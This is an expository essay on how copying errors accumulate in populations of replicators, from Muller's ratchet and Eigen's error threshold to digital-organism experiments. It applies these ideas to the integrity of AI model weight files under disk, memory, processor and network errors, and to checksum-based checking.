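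Of the populations with ten programs, 47 died out, as did one with twenty and none with thirty or more. In the populations that died out, the programs had grown long and accumulated harmful mutations until they produced only offspring that could not reproduce. When LaBar and Adami fixed the error rate at 0.15 per program, whatever its length, none of 100 populations of ten died out. The extinctions therefore depended on the error rate rising with program length, not on small population size alone. Slightly harmful insertions spread by chance and made the programs longer, longer programs had more errors per copy, and those errors did further damage.

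Some extra instructions that were slightly harmful when they first appeared later proved useful, because they gave the programs more material for later mutations to change. The surviving populations of ten evolved a median of four new abilities (simple logic operations that the system rewarded), compared with one in populations of 1,000 or 10,000 and none at the sizes in between. The median of four excludes the 47 populations that died.

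In a second study, *Evolution of drift robustness in small populations*, LaBar and Adami (2017) asked whether small populations evolve some protection against this kind of decay. They evolved 100 populations of 100 programs and 100 populations of 10,000 for 100,000 generations, with 0.1 errors per copy. They then used the most common program from each population to start ten new populations of 50, which ran for 1,000 generations. Programs from the populations of 100 lost a median of 1% of their fitness in this test, and programs from the populations of 10,000 lost 6%.

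The explanation is that programs from small populations have fewer possible errors that do slight harm. LaBar and Adami measured the effect of every possible single-instruction change. In programs from large populations, a median of 31% of changes did slight harm (a fitness loss under 5%), compared with 11% in programs from small ones. Selection removes severe errors even from a population of 50, but slight ones can spread by chance. A program in which most errors are either harmless or disastrous therefore has few harmful errors that can accumulate through the ratchet.

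The small populations had evolved lower fitness than the large ones, 1.85 times the ancestor's against 2.05, so perhaps they were just lower on the same fitness peak. To check this, LaBar and Adami compared programs of equal fitness from the two groups' lineages. Fewer of the possible mutations to the small-population programs were slightly harmful. They also evolved another 100 small populations while blocking every harmful mutation. These reached a fitness of 2.05 but lost 5% of it in the same test once the blocking ended. Small populations seem to end up with robust programs because they can't keep the fitness gains that fragile ones offer.

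In their mathematical model of this effect, populations smaller than 1 + ln(1/κ)/(2ε) are more likely to occupy the robust peak, where ε is that peak's fitness disadvantage and κ is the rate of beneficial mutations divided by their average benefit. With both at 0.01, the critical size is about 231. The small Avida populations ended the main experiment well above their ancestor's fitness, which is impossible in Haigh's model. They gained fitness because beneficial mutations more than made up for the harmful ones that spread.

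A test in Avida gave only weak support to the prediction that recombination also helps small populations. In *Digital Sex*, Misevic (2006) compared sexual and asexual populations over a range of sizes and error rates. Recombination improved survival under some conditions, but the differences were usually small, occurred in a narrow range and took many generations to appear. The surviving asexual populations often had higher average fitness than the sexual ones.

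### When errors are rare

In all these experiments, copying was far less accurate than the copying of computer files. At U = 0.000001, a population of 100,000 gets one new harmful mutation about every ten generations, and nearly all its members are unmutated at any time. The ratchet can then click only if the descendants of a single mutant replace the rest of the population.

Motoo Kimura's approximation gives the chance of this for one mutant as (e^(2s) − 1)/(e^(2Ns) − 1), when s is small. Since N·U mutants arise per generation, harmful mutations take over at a rate of

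N·U·(e^(2s) − 1)/(e^(2Ns) − 1)

per generation. With s = 0.01, the rate is 0.91U for a population of ten, 0.32U for 100 and about 0.00000004U for 1,000. At U = 0.000001, that means one takeover in about 3 million generations for the population of 100 and one in 24 trillion for the population of 1,000.

"Harmful" here means harmful to reproduction. As s approaches zero, the rate at which errors build up approaches U for a population of any size. For example, if a copying error makes a model worse at Welsh, but nobody who decides which copies to duplicate tests its Welsh, selection can't act on the error. Such errors build up at rate U even among a million copies.

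### Copying in a chain and copying from the original

The rate is also exactly U when N = 1, whatever the value of s. A population of one is a chain in which somebody makes a single copy, discards the original, copies that copy, and so on. Selection requires some members to leave more copies than others, which can't happen when there is only one member. A mutation that halves fitness therefore persists as surely as one that reduces it by a thousandth, unless it stops the file from being copied at all.

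After t rounds of copying, the latest copy in a chain has tU harmful errors on average and a probability e^(−tU) of having none. If every copy is instead made from the same saved original, each has U harmful errors on average and a probability e^(−U) of having none, however many copies came before it. With U = 0.1, the hundredth copy in a chain has about ten harmful errors and a 0.0045% chance of having none, while the hundredth copy of a saved original has a 90% chance.

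With U = 0.000001, a chain of 1,000 copies has a 99.9% chance of ending with a clean copy, and a chain of a million has a 37% chance. Better copying therefore only slows the decay of a chain. Making each copy from the original stops the decay at any error rate, as long as the original survives.

Most real copying falls between the two. If each person who receives a file passes it on to two others, the tenth round alone produces 1,024 new copies, each with only 10U errors on average. People in a chain can also restore selection by checking each copy against the original's checksum and rejecting any that doesn't match, because a spoiled copy then leaves no descendants.

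### An archive as a reset

Muller's ratchet is irreversible because the living population holds the only copies of the best sequence. If somebody has kept an intact copy elsewhere, they can reverse a click of the ratchet, the loss of that sequence from the population, by restoring the copy.

Copying from the archive doesn't have to be perfect. Each new copy is free of harmful errors with probability e^(−U), so at U = 0.1 two attempts give a 99% chance of at least one clean copy. Even at U = 2.5, where only 8% of copies are clean, 50 attempts give a chance of nearly 99%. The number of clicks since the archive was made doesn't affect these figures, because the new copies don't descend from the damaged population.

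Getting the restored sequence to spread takes more effort. After one click of the ratchet, it is only a fraction s fitter than the current best class, so a single copy has roughly a 2s chance of founding a lasting line, or 2% at s = 0.01. At that value, someone would have to release about 200 clean copies to be fairly sure of success, or replace the entire population. Replacement is easy with files. LaBar and Adami, for example, could have restarted any of their extinct populations from the stored 15-instruction ancestor.

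A reset removes any improvements that arose after the archive was made, along with the damage. It also requires somebody to notice the deterioration, which is difficult when it is slight, and it requires the archive to stay intact. If the archive's keepers move it to a new disk every few years and discard the old one, the archive is itself a chain of copies, and it decays at rate U per move unless they check each copy.

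### With no errors at all

For any U above zero, the ratchet is certain to click eventually. In Haigh's model, this follows because every member of the population mutates at once with probability (1 − e^(−U))^N in each generation. *Muller's ratchet clicks in finite time* (2013) proves the same for a continuous-time version of the model, for any population size and strength of selection. The wait can be extremely long, however. With N = 100,000, s = 0.01 and U = 0.000001, Kimura's approximation gives about one click in 10^871 generations.

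When U = 0, the load, 1 − e^(−U), is zero, the mutation-free share is 1, and the ratchet cannot click, whatever the population size. This holds even for a chain of single copies, so the thousandth copy is as good as the original.

Even when copying is exact, chance can eliminate the better of two types. Suppose a population of 100 starts with 50 members of one type and 50 of another that is 1% less fit. By Kimura's approximation, the worse type takes over in about 27% of such populations. Average fitness then ends up lower than it began, and the better type is gone for good unless a copy was archived. But every surviving copy is identical to its ancestor in the original population, so fitness can't fall below that of the worst original type. Once only one type is left, fitness stops changing.

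## How accurate digital copying is in practice

Computer hardware alone does not achieve U = 0. Disks, memory chips, processors and network equipment all occasionally corrupt data, and copying a large weight file involves many chances for errors. A model with a trillion 16-bit parameters takes up 1.6 × 10^13 bits, or two terabytes. To copy it to another data centre, one computer reads it from a disk, holds it in memory a piece at a time and sends it over a network, and another computer writes it to a second disk.

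Only undetected errors count towards U. If a drive reports that it can't read part of the file, the copying program can stop or read another copy, so the failure delays the copying but doesn't produce a bad file. In a silent error, the hardware returns wrong data without reporting an error, and later copies inherit the mistake.

### Disks and memory

A drive stores a few extra bits with each block of data as an error-correcting code, which lets it repair slight damage and report damage it can't repair. The code doesn't detect data that was already wrong when the drive received it, or correct data written to the wrong place, because the data and the code still match. Many storage systems therefore keep their own checksums.

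*Unix Tools and the FITO Category Mistake* (2026) gives figures from two large studies of such errors. The storage company NetApp followed 1.53 million drives for 41 months and found more than 400,000 cases in which data didn't match its checksum. The drives' controllers missed 30,000 of these, which were found only by scrubbing, a process that reads all stored data to look for errors. At CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, a six-month study in 2007 wrote about 97 petabytes across 3,000 machines and found 128 megabytes of permanently corrupted data.

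The CERN figures also show why an error rate per bit can mislead. The study recorded 500 errors. If those account for all 128 megabytes of corrupted data, each one spoiled about 256 kilobytes, and there was one for every 194 terabytes written. About 99% of two-terabyte files would then have no damage, and the rest would have a long stretch of corrupted data. The corrupted share of the total, about 1.3 billionths, instead suggests about 20,000 wrong bits in each two-terabyte file. The Poisson formula assumes that errors occur independently, so for files it works better to count these 500 events than to count wrong bits.

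Each piece of the file goes from the disk into memory. *DRAM Errors in the Wild* reports an average of 25,000 to 75,000 errors per megabit in a billion hours of operation, based on most of Google's servers between 2006 and 2008. Two terabytes is 16 million megabits, so if each piece of the file spent one second in such memory, a copy would have 0.1 to 0.3 errors on average. Most copies would still have none, because a few bad modules produced most of the errors. Only about 8% of modules had any error in a given year, and the worst fifth of those accounted for over 94% of the total. This pattern suggests defective memory cells more than stray radiation.

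Server memory corrects nearly all of these errors. The simplest protection is a parity bit, which the hardware sets so that the number of ones in a group of bits is even. One flipped bit makes the number odd, which reveals the error, but two flips make it even again and go undetected. An error-correcting code uses several parity bits, each covering a different selection of the data. When a bit flips, the combination of parity checks that fail identifies it, and the hardware flips it back. The usual code corrects one wrong bit in each word of memory and detects two. A stronger type called chip-kill corrects up to four adjacent bits, enough to correct the failure of a whole 4-bit-wide chip.

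Errors too large to correct affected 1.3% of Google's machines per year. Google shut those machines down and replaced the faulty modules, so these errors were detected. *Story of Two GPUs* (2025) counted ten double-bit errors in a group of Nvidia H100s, the processors on which many large models run, and these were also detected. However, hardware counters leave out any errors that the error-correcting code fails to detect.

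### Processors that compute wrongly

Copying takes little arithmetic, but software often compresses or encrypts a file on the way, and calculating a checksum is arithmetic too. Mistakes in arithmetic are harder to detect than damage to stored data. *TrainSDC* (Xia, Xu and colleagues, 2026) points out that storage systems usually have codes to check data against, whereas a passing fault in a calculation leaves a wrong result but no lasting fault to find.

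Most system software is designed on the assumption that a processor either works or visibly fails. Two papers from 2021 showed that this assumption is unsafe. *Silent Data Corruptions at Scale* (Dixit, Pendharkar and colleagues at Facebook, 2021) described processors that computed wrongly without triggering their built-in error reporting. Facebook tested hundreds of thousands of machines for such faults. *Cores that don't count* (Govindaraju and other Google engineers, 2021) reported errors that manufacturing tests had missed. Meta (2025) now puts the rate at about one fault per thousand devices, compared with one per million for the older kind of random bit flip, and attributes this to the denser circuits of recent chips.

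SRE Weekly's *Issue #273*, a newsletter for engineers who keep large systems running, quotes an example from the Google paper. One faulty core made the same mistake when encrypting data as when decrypting it, so the two mistakes cancelled out. A file encrypted on that core would have looked perfect when checked there, but every other machine would have decrypted it to gibberish. A check is therefore more useful if a different machine does it.

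These rates count faulty devices, and there is no good way to convert them into errors per bit. In *SDCs in the Wild*, Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) repeatedly ran the calculations that had exposed faulty processors at ByteDance, the company behind TikTok. Some of the processors made errors on every run, and others as rarely as once in a hundred million runs.

### The network

Internet software splits a file into packets, and the widely used protocol TCP gives each packet a 16-bit checksum. The checksum is little more than a sum of the packet's contents, so it stays the same if two 16-bit words swap places. Individual network links add stronger checks, but according to Partridge (2020), older research traced most errors to the computers and routers at either end of a link, where the link's check doesn't apply.

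*Fast End-to-End Integrity Verification for High-Speed File Transfers* (2018) cites an estimate that TCP lets through one bad packet in every 16 million to 10 billion. A two-terabyte file takes about 1.3 billion packets of 1,500 bytes, so roughly 0.1 to 80 bad packets would get through per copy.

Measurements of whole transfers fall within that wide range. Liu, Kettimuthu and colleagues (2018), in *Cross-Geography Scientific Data Transferring Trends and Behavior*, found that corruption was "not negligible" when scientists moved large data sets. Shannigrahi and Partridge, in *Big Data, Transmission Errors, and the Internet*, report that study's figure as one file in 121 arriving with the wrong checksum, over four years of transfers on an American research network. *Design and Evaluation of a Simple Data Interface for Efficient Data Transfer* (2020) quotes a rate of at least one failure per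 1.26 terabytes moved from storage to storage, but adds that this is probably too high because files edited during transfer also fail the check.

### The value of U for a weight file

Suppose, for illustration, that unchecked copying gets one bit in 10^15 wrong. For the trillion-parameter model, U is then 0.016. If the model's advantage over its mutants is 1%, the threshold condition U < ln σ requires U to be below 0.00995. Unchecked copying would therefore exceed the error threshold if every bit mattered.

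The measured rates give values of U on both sides of the illustrative one:

| Basis of the estimate | U for a two-terabyte copy | Copies without errors | Attempts per good copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CERN disks, from *Unix Tools and the FITO Category Mistake* | 0.010 | 99.0% | 1.010 |
| Illustrative rate, 10^−15 per bit | 0.016 | 98.4% | 1.016 |
| Long-distance transfers, from *Design and Evaluation of a Simple Data Interface for Efficient Data Transfer* | 1.6 | 20% | 4.9 |

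The number of attempts is e^U. This is also the superiority σ the original would need to survive unchecked copying, so at the long-distance rate it would have to replicate about five times as fast as its mutants. All three rows treat errors as independent. In reality, faulty equipment often causes errors in bursts, so more copies would be clean than the table suggests, and the faulty ones would contain more errors.

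### What checking costs

*Globus Service Enhancements for Exascale Applications and Facilities* (2025) describes how Globus, a service that moves large scientific files, deals with such errors. By default it works like this:

1. The sending computer calculates a checksum of the file as it reads it.
2. The receiving computer writes the file to its own storage.
3. The receiving computer reads the file back from storage and calculates a second checksum.
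4. If the two values differ, Globus records an error and repeats the transfer.

This tests the whole route, including the destination disk, which TCP's checks don't cover. Step 3 must read the file from the disk itself. If the operating system supplies a copy still in memory, the check will pass even if the data on the disk is wrong.

A randomly corrupted file has a 1 in 2^x chance of matching an x-bit checksum. Shannigrahi and Partridge calculate that if one file in 121 is corrupted and the checksum has 32 bits, about one transfer in 520 billion would deliver a corrupted file that passes the check. They mention a server that handles some 44 billion requests a year. At that rate, a corrupted file would pass about once every 12 years. With a 256-bit checksum, the probability that a corrupted file passes is about 10^−77, which is too small to expect it ever to happen by chance.

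Shannigrahi and Partridge call cryptographic checksums mediocre at catching errors. The simpler codes used on network links, known as CRCs, are guaranteed to catch some common kinds of error, such as any run of errors shorter than the code, whereas a cryptographic checksum is only very likely to catch them. That criticism is fair for a 32-bit checksum, but a 256-bit one is so unlikely to miss an error that a guarantee would add nothing useful.

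Retrying failed copies adds little work. At the illustrative rate, a good copy takes 1.016 attempts on average, or 1.6% more copying. A large population without checks would instead carry a permanent mutational load of about 1.6%. At the long-distance rate, the sender can split the file into 1,000 pieces with a checksum for each, rather than send the whole file five times. About one or two pieces fail, and resending only those adds less than 0.2% to the transfer.

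Checking each copy makes every copying error lethal in evolutionary terms, so corrupted copies can't displace the best file. Retries slow all files of the same length equally, so a file with a 1% advantage keeps its full advantage.

People need the original's checksums to check a copy of a copy. Shannigrahi and Partridge observe that scientists who want to be sure of their data go back to the site that first published it rather than use copies held elsewhere. They propose that publishers sign a list of checksums for the pieces of each file. Anyone could then safely use the nearest copy, however many generations removed from the original.

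### Whether every bit matters

The calculation of U above treated every wrong bit as harmful, but the damage to a 16-bit number depends greatly on which bit flips. The common bfloat16 format has one bit for the sign, eight for the exponent, which sets the number's scale, and seven for its digits. Flipping the last digit bit of a weight of 0.01 changes it by less than 1%. Flipping the top exponent bit multiplies it by 2^128, or about 3 × 10^38, and a weight that large can dominate the result of every calculation that uses it.

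A flip enlarges a weight in this way only if it turns a zero into a one. *Concurrent Linguistic Error Detection (CLED)* (2024) found that flips of the top exponent bit did severe damage to the language model T5, while flips of the next four bits did slight damage on average. Those four bits were already ones in about 99% of cases, so flipping them almost always shrank the weight.

In *Not All Errors Are Equal*, Huang, Di and Li (2026) tested three models of about 4 to 9 billion parameters on 13 sets of tasks. In each trial they flipped one random bit, either in a stored weight or in an intermediate result. Accuracy fell by at most about four percentage points on multiple-choice questions and five on tasks that required written answers. When the flipped bit was in a weight from the start of each trial, average scores fell from 76.3% to 74.9% on a set of science questions and from 42.4% to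 38.2% on a programming test.

Those averages probably combine many harmless flips with a few ruinous ones. If a ruinous flip reduces the score to zero and other flips do nothing, about 2% of flips were ruinous in the science test and 10% in the programming test. Those shares are in line with the top exponent bit being one bit in 16, or about 6%. They may be too high for a whole file, because Huang and colleagues picked a part of the model before picking a bit within it, which could give small but sensitive parts more than their share of errors.

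Models stored as 8-bit integers, which have no exponent, seem much more resistant to bit flips. *Rotated Robustness* (2026) reports 500 trials on OPT-125M, a small language model, with three bits in every 10,000 flipped at random. The affected layers have about 85 million weights, so each trial flipped around 200,000 bits. In most trials the model still predicted text about as well as normal, but in 26 (5.2%) it lost that ability. When the researchers replayed faults from the failed trials one at a time, they found single bits that could do the same damage alone. If one such bit caused the failure in each of the 26 trials, about one bit in four million can wreck the model when flipped.

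For a 16-bit file at the illustrative error rate, counting only ruinous flips reduces U from 0.016 to between 0.0003 and 0.0016. This is well below the threshold of 0.00995, so unchecked copying would not cross it after all. It would still be a poor way to preserve a model, because a chain of unchecked copies would suffer a ruinous flip about once in every 600 to 3,000 copies, and less harmful errors would build up with nothing to remove them.

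This estimate also assumes that errors arrive one bit at a time. An error like those at CERN corrupts 256 kilobytes, or about 130,000 neighbouring 16-bit weights. If it fills them with random bits, roughly half will have a one in the top exponent position. The tolerance for single flips therefore gives little protection against the bursts that disks and networks produce. At the long-distance rate, even isolated errors would take U over the 1% threshold.

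### Errors that checksums miss

A matching checksum shows that a file has not changed since the first checksum, but it can't detect earlier errors. Globus, for example, calculates its first checksum while reading the file. If the source disk returns wrong data then, the checksum will match that data and the bad copy will pass. A checksum that the developer calculated when first saving the file would expose the error.

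Training can introduce errors before there is a finished file to check. Xia and colleagues report that the team that trained Google's Gemini models estimated that silent errors could affect training every one to two weeks. Zheng and colleagues cite similar figures from Meta, whose training runs on 16,000 processors had a hardware failure about every 2.78 hours. Silent errors caused about 1.4% of these failures, or roughly one every eight days.

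The most detailed recent evidence comes from ByteDance's records. Zheng and colleagues examined 23 faulty processors from the company's training clusters and describe a system that has handled 40 incidents. Standard hardware tests had missed more than 60% of the faulty devices. Only a quarter of the faults appeared in testing before the processors went into service, and 40% appeared about a year later. Memory error counts gave no warning because the memory worked correctly and the faults were in the arithmetic.

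In one case, engineers started ten training runs from the same saved version of a model. The loss, which measures how badly a model predicts its training data, rose sharply in six of the runs, at different points each time. A software bug would normally appear at the same point in every run, so the engineers suspected the hardware and eventually took the affected machines out of service. Any version saved after such an error may contain its effects, and a checksum of that version would not detect them, because it only checks that later copies match the version that was saved.

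Xia and colleagues injected errors into the training of two small language models. Errors in the calculations that determine which earlier words a model attends to barely changed the loss at first, but they changed it most by the end of training. Errors elsewhere in the forward calculation often caused larger, more noticeable jumps in the loss that later training mostly repaired. Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026), in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, found that recomputing the latest training step after a warning sign could effectively limit the damage in models of up to 1.3 billion parameters.

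Checksums also can't detect mistakes about which file to copy. If a developer uploads version 3 of a model under the name of version 4, every download will match its published checksum, and every user will have an exact copy of the wrong model. Signing the list of checksums doesn't reveal the mistake, because a signature proves only who published the file.

Even a perfect copy of the right file can behave differently on another computer. Computers round the results of arithmetic, so the order in which they add numbers can affect the total. In one common 16-bit format, 2048 + 1 rounds back to 2048, so adding 1 twice still gives 2048, but adding the two ones first gives 2050. Zheng and colleagues found that a different network layout changed the course of a training run because it changed the order of additions. Moving a run from 128 processors to 64 changed the loss more than a faulty processor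 did. They measured this in training, but the same rounding happens when people use a finished model, so identical weight files can give slightly different answers. ByteDance removed these differences from its training runs by performing the operations in a fixed order, which changed the time per training step by less than 0.01%.

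## What selection can do when copies are exact

Checking each copy of a file brings the error rate so close to zero that the theoretical limit, μ = 0, describes it well. In that limit, selection can act only on differences already in the population. Once one type has taken over, the population can no longer adapt, even if conditions change. In experiments with self-copying programs, however, some programs produce altered offspring even when the computer copies every symbol correctly.

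### Selection uses up variety

Biologists call Eigen's equation without copying errors the replicator equation:

dx_i/dt = (A_i − E) x_i

The ratio between the shares of two types with replication rates A_i and A_j grows as e^((A_i − A_j)t), so the faster type eventually takes over even if the difference in rates is small. If one copy in a million belongs to a type that replicates 1% faster than the rest, that type makes up half the population after about 1,380 generations. After another 1,380, only about one copy in a million belongs to the old type.

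Multiplying the equation by A_i and adding up all the types gives the speed at which the average improves:

dE/dt = Σ_i x_i (A_i − E)²

The right-hand side is the variance of the replication rates. If half of a population replicates at rate 1 and half at 1.1, the average rate is rising by 0.0025 per generation. When the faster type reaches 99% of the population, the average rises 25 times more slowly, and it stops rising when the slower type is gone.

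When copies are exact, the best type present at the start limits the total gain, because selection has no variation left to act on once that type has taken over. A larger starting collection raises this limit only slowly. If replication rates follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5% of the mean, the best of 1,000 types is on average about 16% faster than the mean, and the best of a million is about 24% faster. A thousandfold increase in starting variety therefore adds only about eight percentage points.

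### The wait for a helpful error

Very rare errors allow adaptation to continue, but slowly. Let U_b be the average number of helpful errors per copy. A population of N members then produces N·U_b helpful mutants per generation, and each has a chance of about 2s of escaping early loss by bad luck. Successful new mutations therefore arise at a rate of about

2·N·U_b·s

per generation. With N = 10^6, U_b = 10^−9 and s = 0.01, a helpful mutant appears about once in 1,000 generations. Only one in 50 succeeds, so the average wait is about 50,000 generations. The successful mutant then needs only about 2,800 generations to take over, which means that the population is uniform, or nearly so, about 95% of the time.

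Cutting U_b by a factor of 1,000 lengthens the wait to 50 million generations but doesn't slow the takeover. A population 1,000 times as large would restore the original wait. But no realistic population could make up for a 256-bit checksum. If 1.6% of copies are corrupt before checking and one in 10^77 of those passes the check, a population of a million would wait more than 10^74 generations for a success, even if every undetected error gave a 1% advantage.

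In *Tempo and mode in quasispecies evolution*, Krug simulated evolution with strong selection and rare mutations. He gave every sequence of ten bits a random replication rate, which produces about 93 local peaks on average. A local peak is a sequence that replicates faster than every sequence one error away. The population moved to a local peak within a step or two, stayed there for a while, then jumped abruptly to a better one and stayed there longer. It bypassed most of the peaks and always reached the best one eventually, but this took very long when the best two sequences had almost the same replication rate.

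Krug's population always reached the best peak because it was infinite, so even the rarest combination of errors was present in some tiny amount. Krug concedes that an infinite population is not entirely appropriate for modelling jumps between peaks, which depend on small numbers of mutants. A finite population might never produce the combination it needs. Krug also started each run with a single sequence, so if μ were exactly zero, every population would have stayed where it began.

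### Following a moving peak

In a changing environment, a population needs mutants that can take over when its best sequence is no longer the fittest. *Error Thresholds on Dynamic Fitness-Landscapes* (Nilsson and Snoad, 1999) presents a calculation of how accurate copying can be before the population can no longer adapt to the changes.

Their model is the single-peak landscape, except that every τ generations the peak moves to a randomly chosen sequence that differs from the old best one at a single site. The old best sequence then loses its replication advantage. The population can follow the peak only if copying errors have already produced enough copies of the new best sequence.

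"Enough" has an exact meaning here. When the peak arrives at a sequence, that sequence has some starting share of the population. It grows for τ generations, and meanwhile its copying errors produce its neighbours. If the neighbour to which the peak moves next has at least the same share that the current best sequence started with, the population keeps up. If each new best sequence starts with a smaller share than the last, the population eventually loses the peak. This gives the condition

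[μσ / ((σ − 1)(1 − μ))] · [e^((Qσ − 1)τ) − e^((Q − 1)τ)] > 1

where Q = (1 − μ)^L is the share of exact copies. The left side is small when μ is large, because the best sequence makes too few exact copies to grow. It is also small when μ is close to zero, because the best sequence grows quickly but almost never produces the neighbour that the population will need.

The condition therefore sets a highest and a lowest workable error rate. For a tall peak, the lowest is approximately

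μ_min ≈ e^(−(σ − 1)τ)

or, in terms of copying accuracy per site, a maximum of 1 − e^(−(σ − 1)τ). With 50 sites, σ = 5 and a peak that moves every two generations, μ has to lie between about 0.0003 and 0.012. If the peak stood still, any error rate up to 0.032 would do, including zero. The best rate for following the peak is about 1/(στL), or 0.002 in this example, which amounts to one error in every ten copies.

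The lowest workable error rate does not depend on sequence length, but the highest falls as sequences get longer, so for a long enough sequence no error rate works. If the peak moves every ten generations, a 50-site sequence can follow it only if σ is at least 1.7, and a sequence of a billion sites needs a σ of at least 3.5.

The minimum error rate is very small in many cases. With σ = 6 and τ = 10, it is about 2 × 10^−22 per site. This result again assumes an infinite population, in which any share, however small, can grow back. At that error rate, a population of a million would contain about 2 × 10^−16 copies of the next best sequence on average when the peak moved. To contain one copy on average, it would need an error rate of nearly one in a million. Nilsson and Snoad mention that finite populations behave quite differently near this limit.

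At μ = 0 the left side of the condition is zero, so the population cannot keep up with the moving peak, however high the peak is or however slowly it moves. A population with plenty of initial variety could follow the first few moves, but selection quickly removes that variety. With σ = 5, the abundance of the other sequences relative to the best one falls by a factor of about 3,000 for every two generations spent on one peak.

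The model makes the harsh assumption that after each move of the peak, the old best sequence is no better than a random one. It also makes the mild assumption that the peak always moves by exactly one site. Following a move of several sites would require several errors at once, or a series of intermediate mutants with no advantage. As in Eigen's original model, a population that loses the peak does not die out.

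### The "fidelity catastrophe"

In *Stochastic Multistability of Clonallike States in the Eigen Model*, Crosato, Spinney and Morris (2025) report that very accurate copying can prevent the fittest type from reliably dominating a finite population, even when the fitness landscape is fixed. They call this the fidelity catastrophe, by analogy with the error catastrophe caused by too many copying errors.

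They used a version of Eigen's model in which births and deaths happen at random. The population has N members and there are m possible variants. Most variants replicate at rate α, the best replicates at α + Δα, and all die at rate ω. A fraction Q of new copies are exact, and the rest are copies of other variants. The critical value of Q is

Q_crit = [α(m + 2N − 1) − (m − 1)ω] / [(m − 1)Δα + 2α(m + N − 1)]

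Below this value, the population is usually a mixture close to the one Eigen's equations predict. Above it, the population tends to be nearly clonal, with almost all its members belonging to one variant, and occasionally a different variant takes over.

The formula becomes much simpler if births balance deaths (α = ω) and the best variant has only a slight advantage. The critical mutation rate per copy, 1 − Q_crit, is then approximately

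(m − 1) / (N + m − 1)

When N is much larger than m, errors at this rate produce about one new copy of each variant per generation. Higher rates keep every variant present, while at lower rates variants disappear by chance before errors replace them.

The switching happens because chance affects mixed populations more than uniform ones. Every birth or death changes the proportions in a mixed population, but replacing one member of a uniform population with an identical one changes nothing. Random births and deaths carry the population into a uniform state, where it stays until a new mutant happens to spread. This is ordinary genetic drift. Population geneticists call the condition the weak-mutation limit, and Crosato and colleagues extended it to large numbers of variants.

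Their simulations used sequences of four bits, giving 16 variants. In one run, about 1,585 members copied with an error rate of 0.0032 per bit, slightly above the critical rate, and the shares of the variants fluctuated around Eigen's solution. In another, 100 members copied with an error rate of 0.00016, far below the critical rate, and one variant after another made up nearly the whole population. Across a range of population sizes and error rates, the formula correctly predicted the trend of the transition but not its exact position.

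The number of variants matters because the critical mutation rate rises with m. A genome of L bases has 4^L possible sequences, which for any real genome is far more than the number of individuals. Crosato and colleagues show that the fidelity threshold and a generalised error threshold then converge. A population would always have either too many errors or too few, and either way the fittest variant would not reliably be the most common.

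That conclusion depends heavily on how much better the best variant is. In the simulations, the advantage was ten times the error rate per bit, which kept Eigen's solution comparable across runs but made selection weaker as copying became more accurate. In the switching run, the best variant replicated only 0.16% faster than the others, a difference that chance easily overrides among 100 members. In a standard birth-and-death model with rare mutations, a population of N members spends about r^(N − 1) times as long in the best variant as in any other one, where r is the ratio of their replication rates. For the switching run, that means 7% of the time in the best of the 16 variants, hardly more than the 6% expected by chance. With a 10% advantage and the same population size, it would be about 99.9%.

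A population in this second case is still in the "catastrophe" by the formula, because the formula depends only weakly on the advantage. Yet nearly all its members belong to the best variant nearly all the time, and it has no cloud of inferior mutants. Crosato and colleagues acknowledge that they did not calculate how often switches occur, and that the best variant might take extremely long to lose its place when its advantage is large. They also point out that many mutations have no effect on fitness, so the number of meaningfully different variants is much smaller than 4^L. "Catastrophe" therefore seems too strong a word except when fitness differences are so small that drift outweighs selection in a population of that size.

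At exactly zero error, the formula puts every finite population in the switching regime, however large, but no switch can happen because no new mutants arise. One of the original variants takes over permanently. Suppose the best variant is 10% faster than the others and has 6 of the 100 original members. It wins in only about 44% of populations, and the rest are stuck with an inferior variant. With a tiny error rate, new mutants would eventually let every population switch to the best variant, which would then dominate 99.9% of the time.

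### Programs that rearrange themselves

All these models assume that a copy with no wrong symbols is the same type as its parent. This is true of a file that a computer duplicates from end to end, but it need not be true of a program that copies itself, because it may copy the wrong part of itself, put the copy in the wrong place or stop too soon. Researchers can test this in artificial worlds of self-copying programs by turning off the random mutations they normally impose.

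The biologist Thomas Ray built Tierra, one of the earliest such worlds, in which short programs compete for memory and processor time. Ray's *Evolution, Ecology and Optimization of Digital Organisms* contrasts programs of this kind, which copy themselves, with data structures that the simulator copies. When he ran Tierra with its mutations switched off, he was surprised to find that new kinds of program still appeared.

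One source of new programs in Tierra was an accidental form of sex. Some programs were parasites, which had no copying instructions of their own and ran those of a neighbour. Tierra deleted programs to make room, and sometimes it deleted the neighbour while a parasite was halfway through copying itself. If another program then moved into the vacant memory, the parasite carried on with whatever instructions it found there. Its offspring could combine pieces of different programs, even though the computer had copied every instruction correctly. This required parasites, so it probably couldn't happen in a population that contained only the program Ray had written to start Tierra.

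Recombination can create a lot of variety without any errors. If two programs differ at 20 sites and offspring can take either version of each, there are 2^20, or about a million, possible offspring. But this supply is finite. If every surviving program has the same symbol at a site, exchanging that site changes nothing.

In Avida, which LaBar and Adami used to study small populations, offspring can differ from their parents for an even simpler reason: a parent may split off its copy before finishing it. According to *Does self-replication imply evolvability?* (2015), an Avida program has to reserve new memory, copy itself into it and then split it off as a separate program. The new memory initially contains placeholder instructions that do nothing, so an unfinished copy keeps some of them in place of working instructions.

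*Evolvability tradeoffs in emergent digital replicators* (2015) distinguishes self-replicators, which consistently make identical offspring, from proto-replicators, which consistently make offspring that differ from themselves. A proto-replicator's own instructions cause the difference, so its offspring would still differ if the imposed mutation rate were zero. *Does self-replication imply evolvability?* calls such changes implicit mutations and notes that living things have no similar mechanism, although early replicators may also have undergone large changes because they lacked error correction.

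Implicit mutations alone are unlikely to keep evolution going for long. If an offspring depends only on its parent's instructions, a proto-replicator's descendants are determined in advance. They eventually reach a program that can't reproduce, a program that copies itself exactly, or a loop in which a few programs produce one another in turn. An exact copier will often outgrow its relatives because it produces no broken offspring, and the variation then ends.

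### Replicators from random bytes

Tierra and Avida usually start with a hand-written replicator. Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues (2024), in *Computational Life*, started with random bytes instead and asked whether replicators would appear by themselves. Most of their experiments used a programming language called BFF, which has only ten instructions. These move two pointers along a tape, copy a byte from one pointer to the other, add or subtract one from a byte, and form loops. All other byte values do nothing when executed.

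The "soup", as they call it, contained 131,072 tapes of 64 random bytes. In each round, or epoch, the simulation did the following:

1. It picked pairs of tapes at random and joined each pair into one tape of 128 bytes.
2. It ran the joined tape as a program for a limited number of steps. Since the program and its data share the tape, the program could overwrite itself or its partner.
3. It cut the tape in half and returned both halves to the soup.
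4. In most runs, it also changed a few bytes at random.

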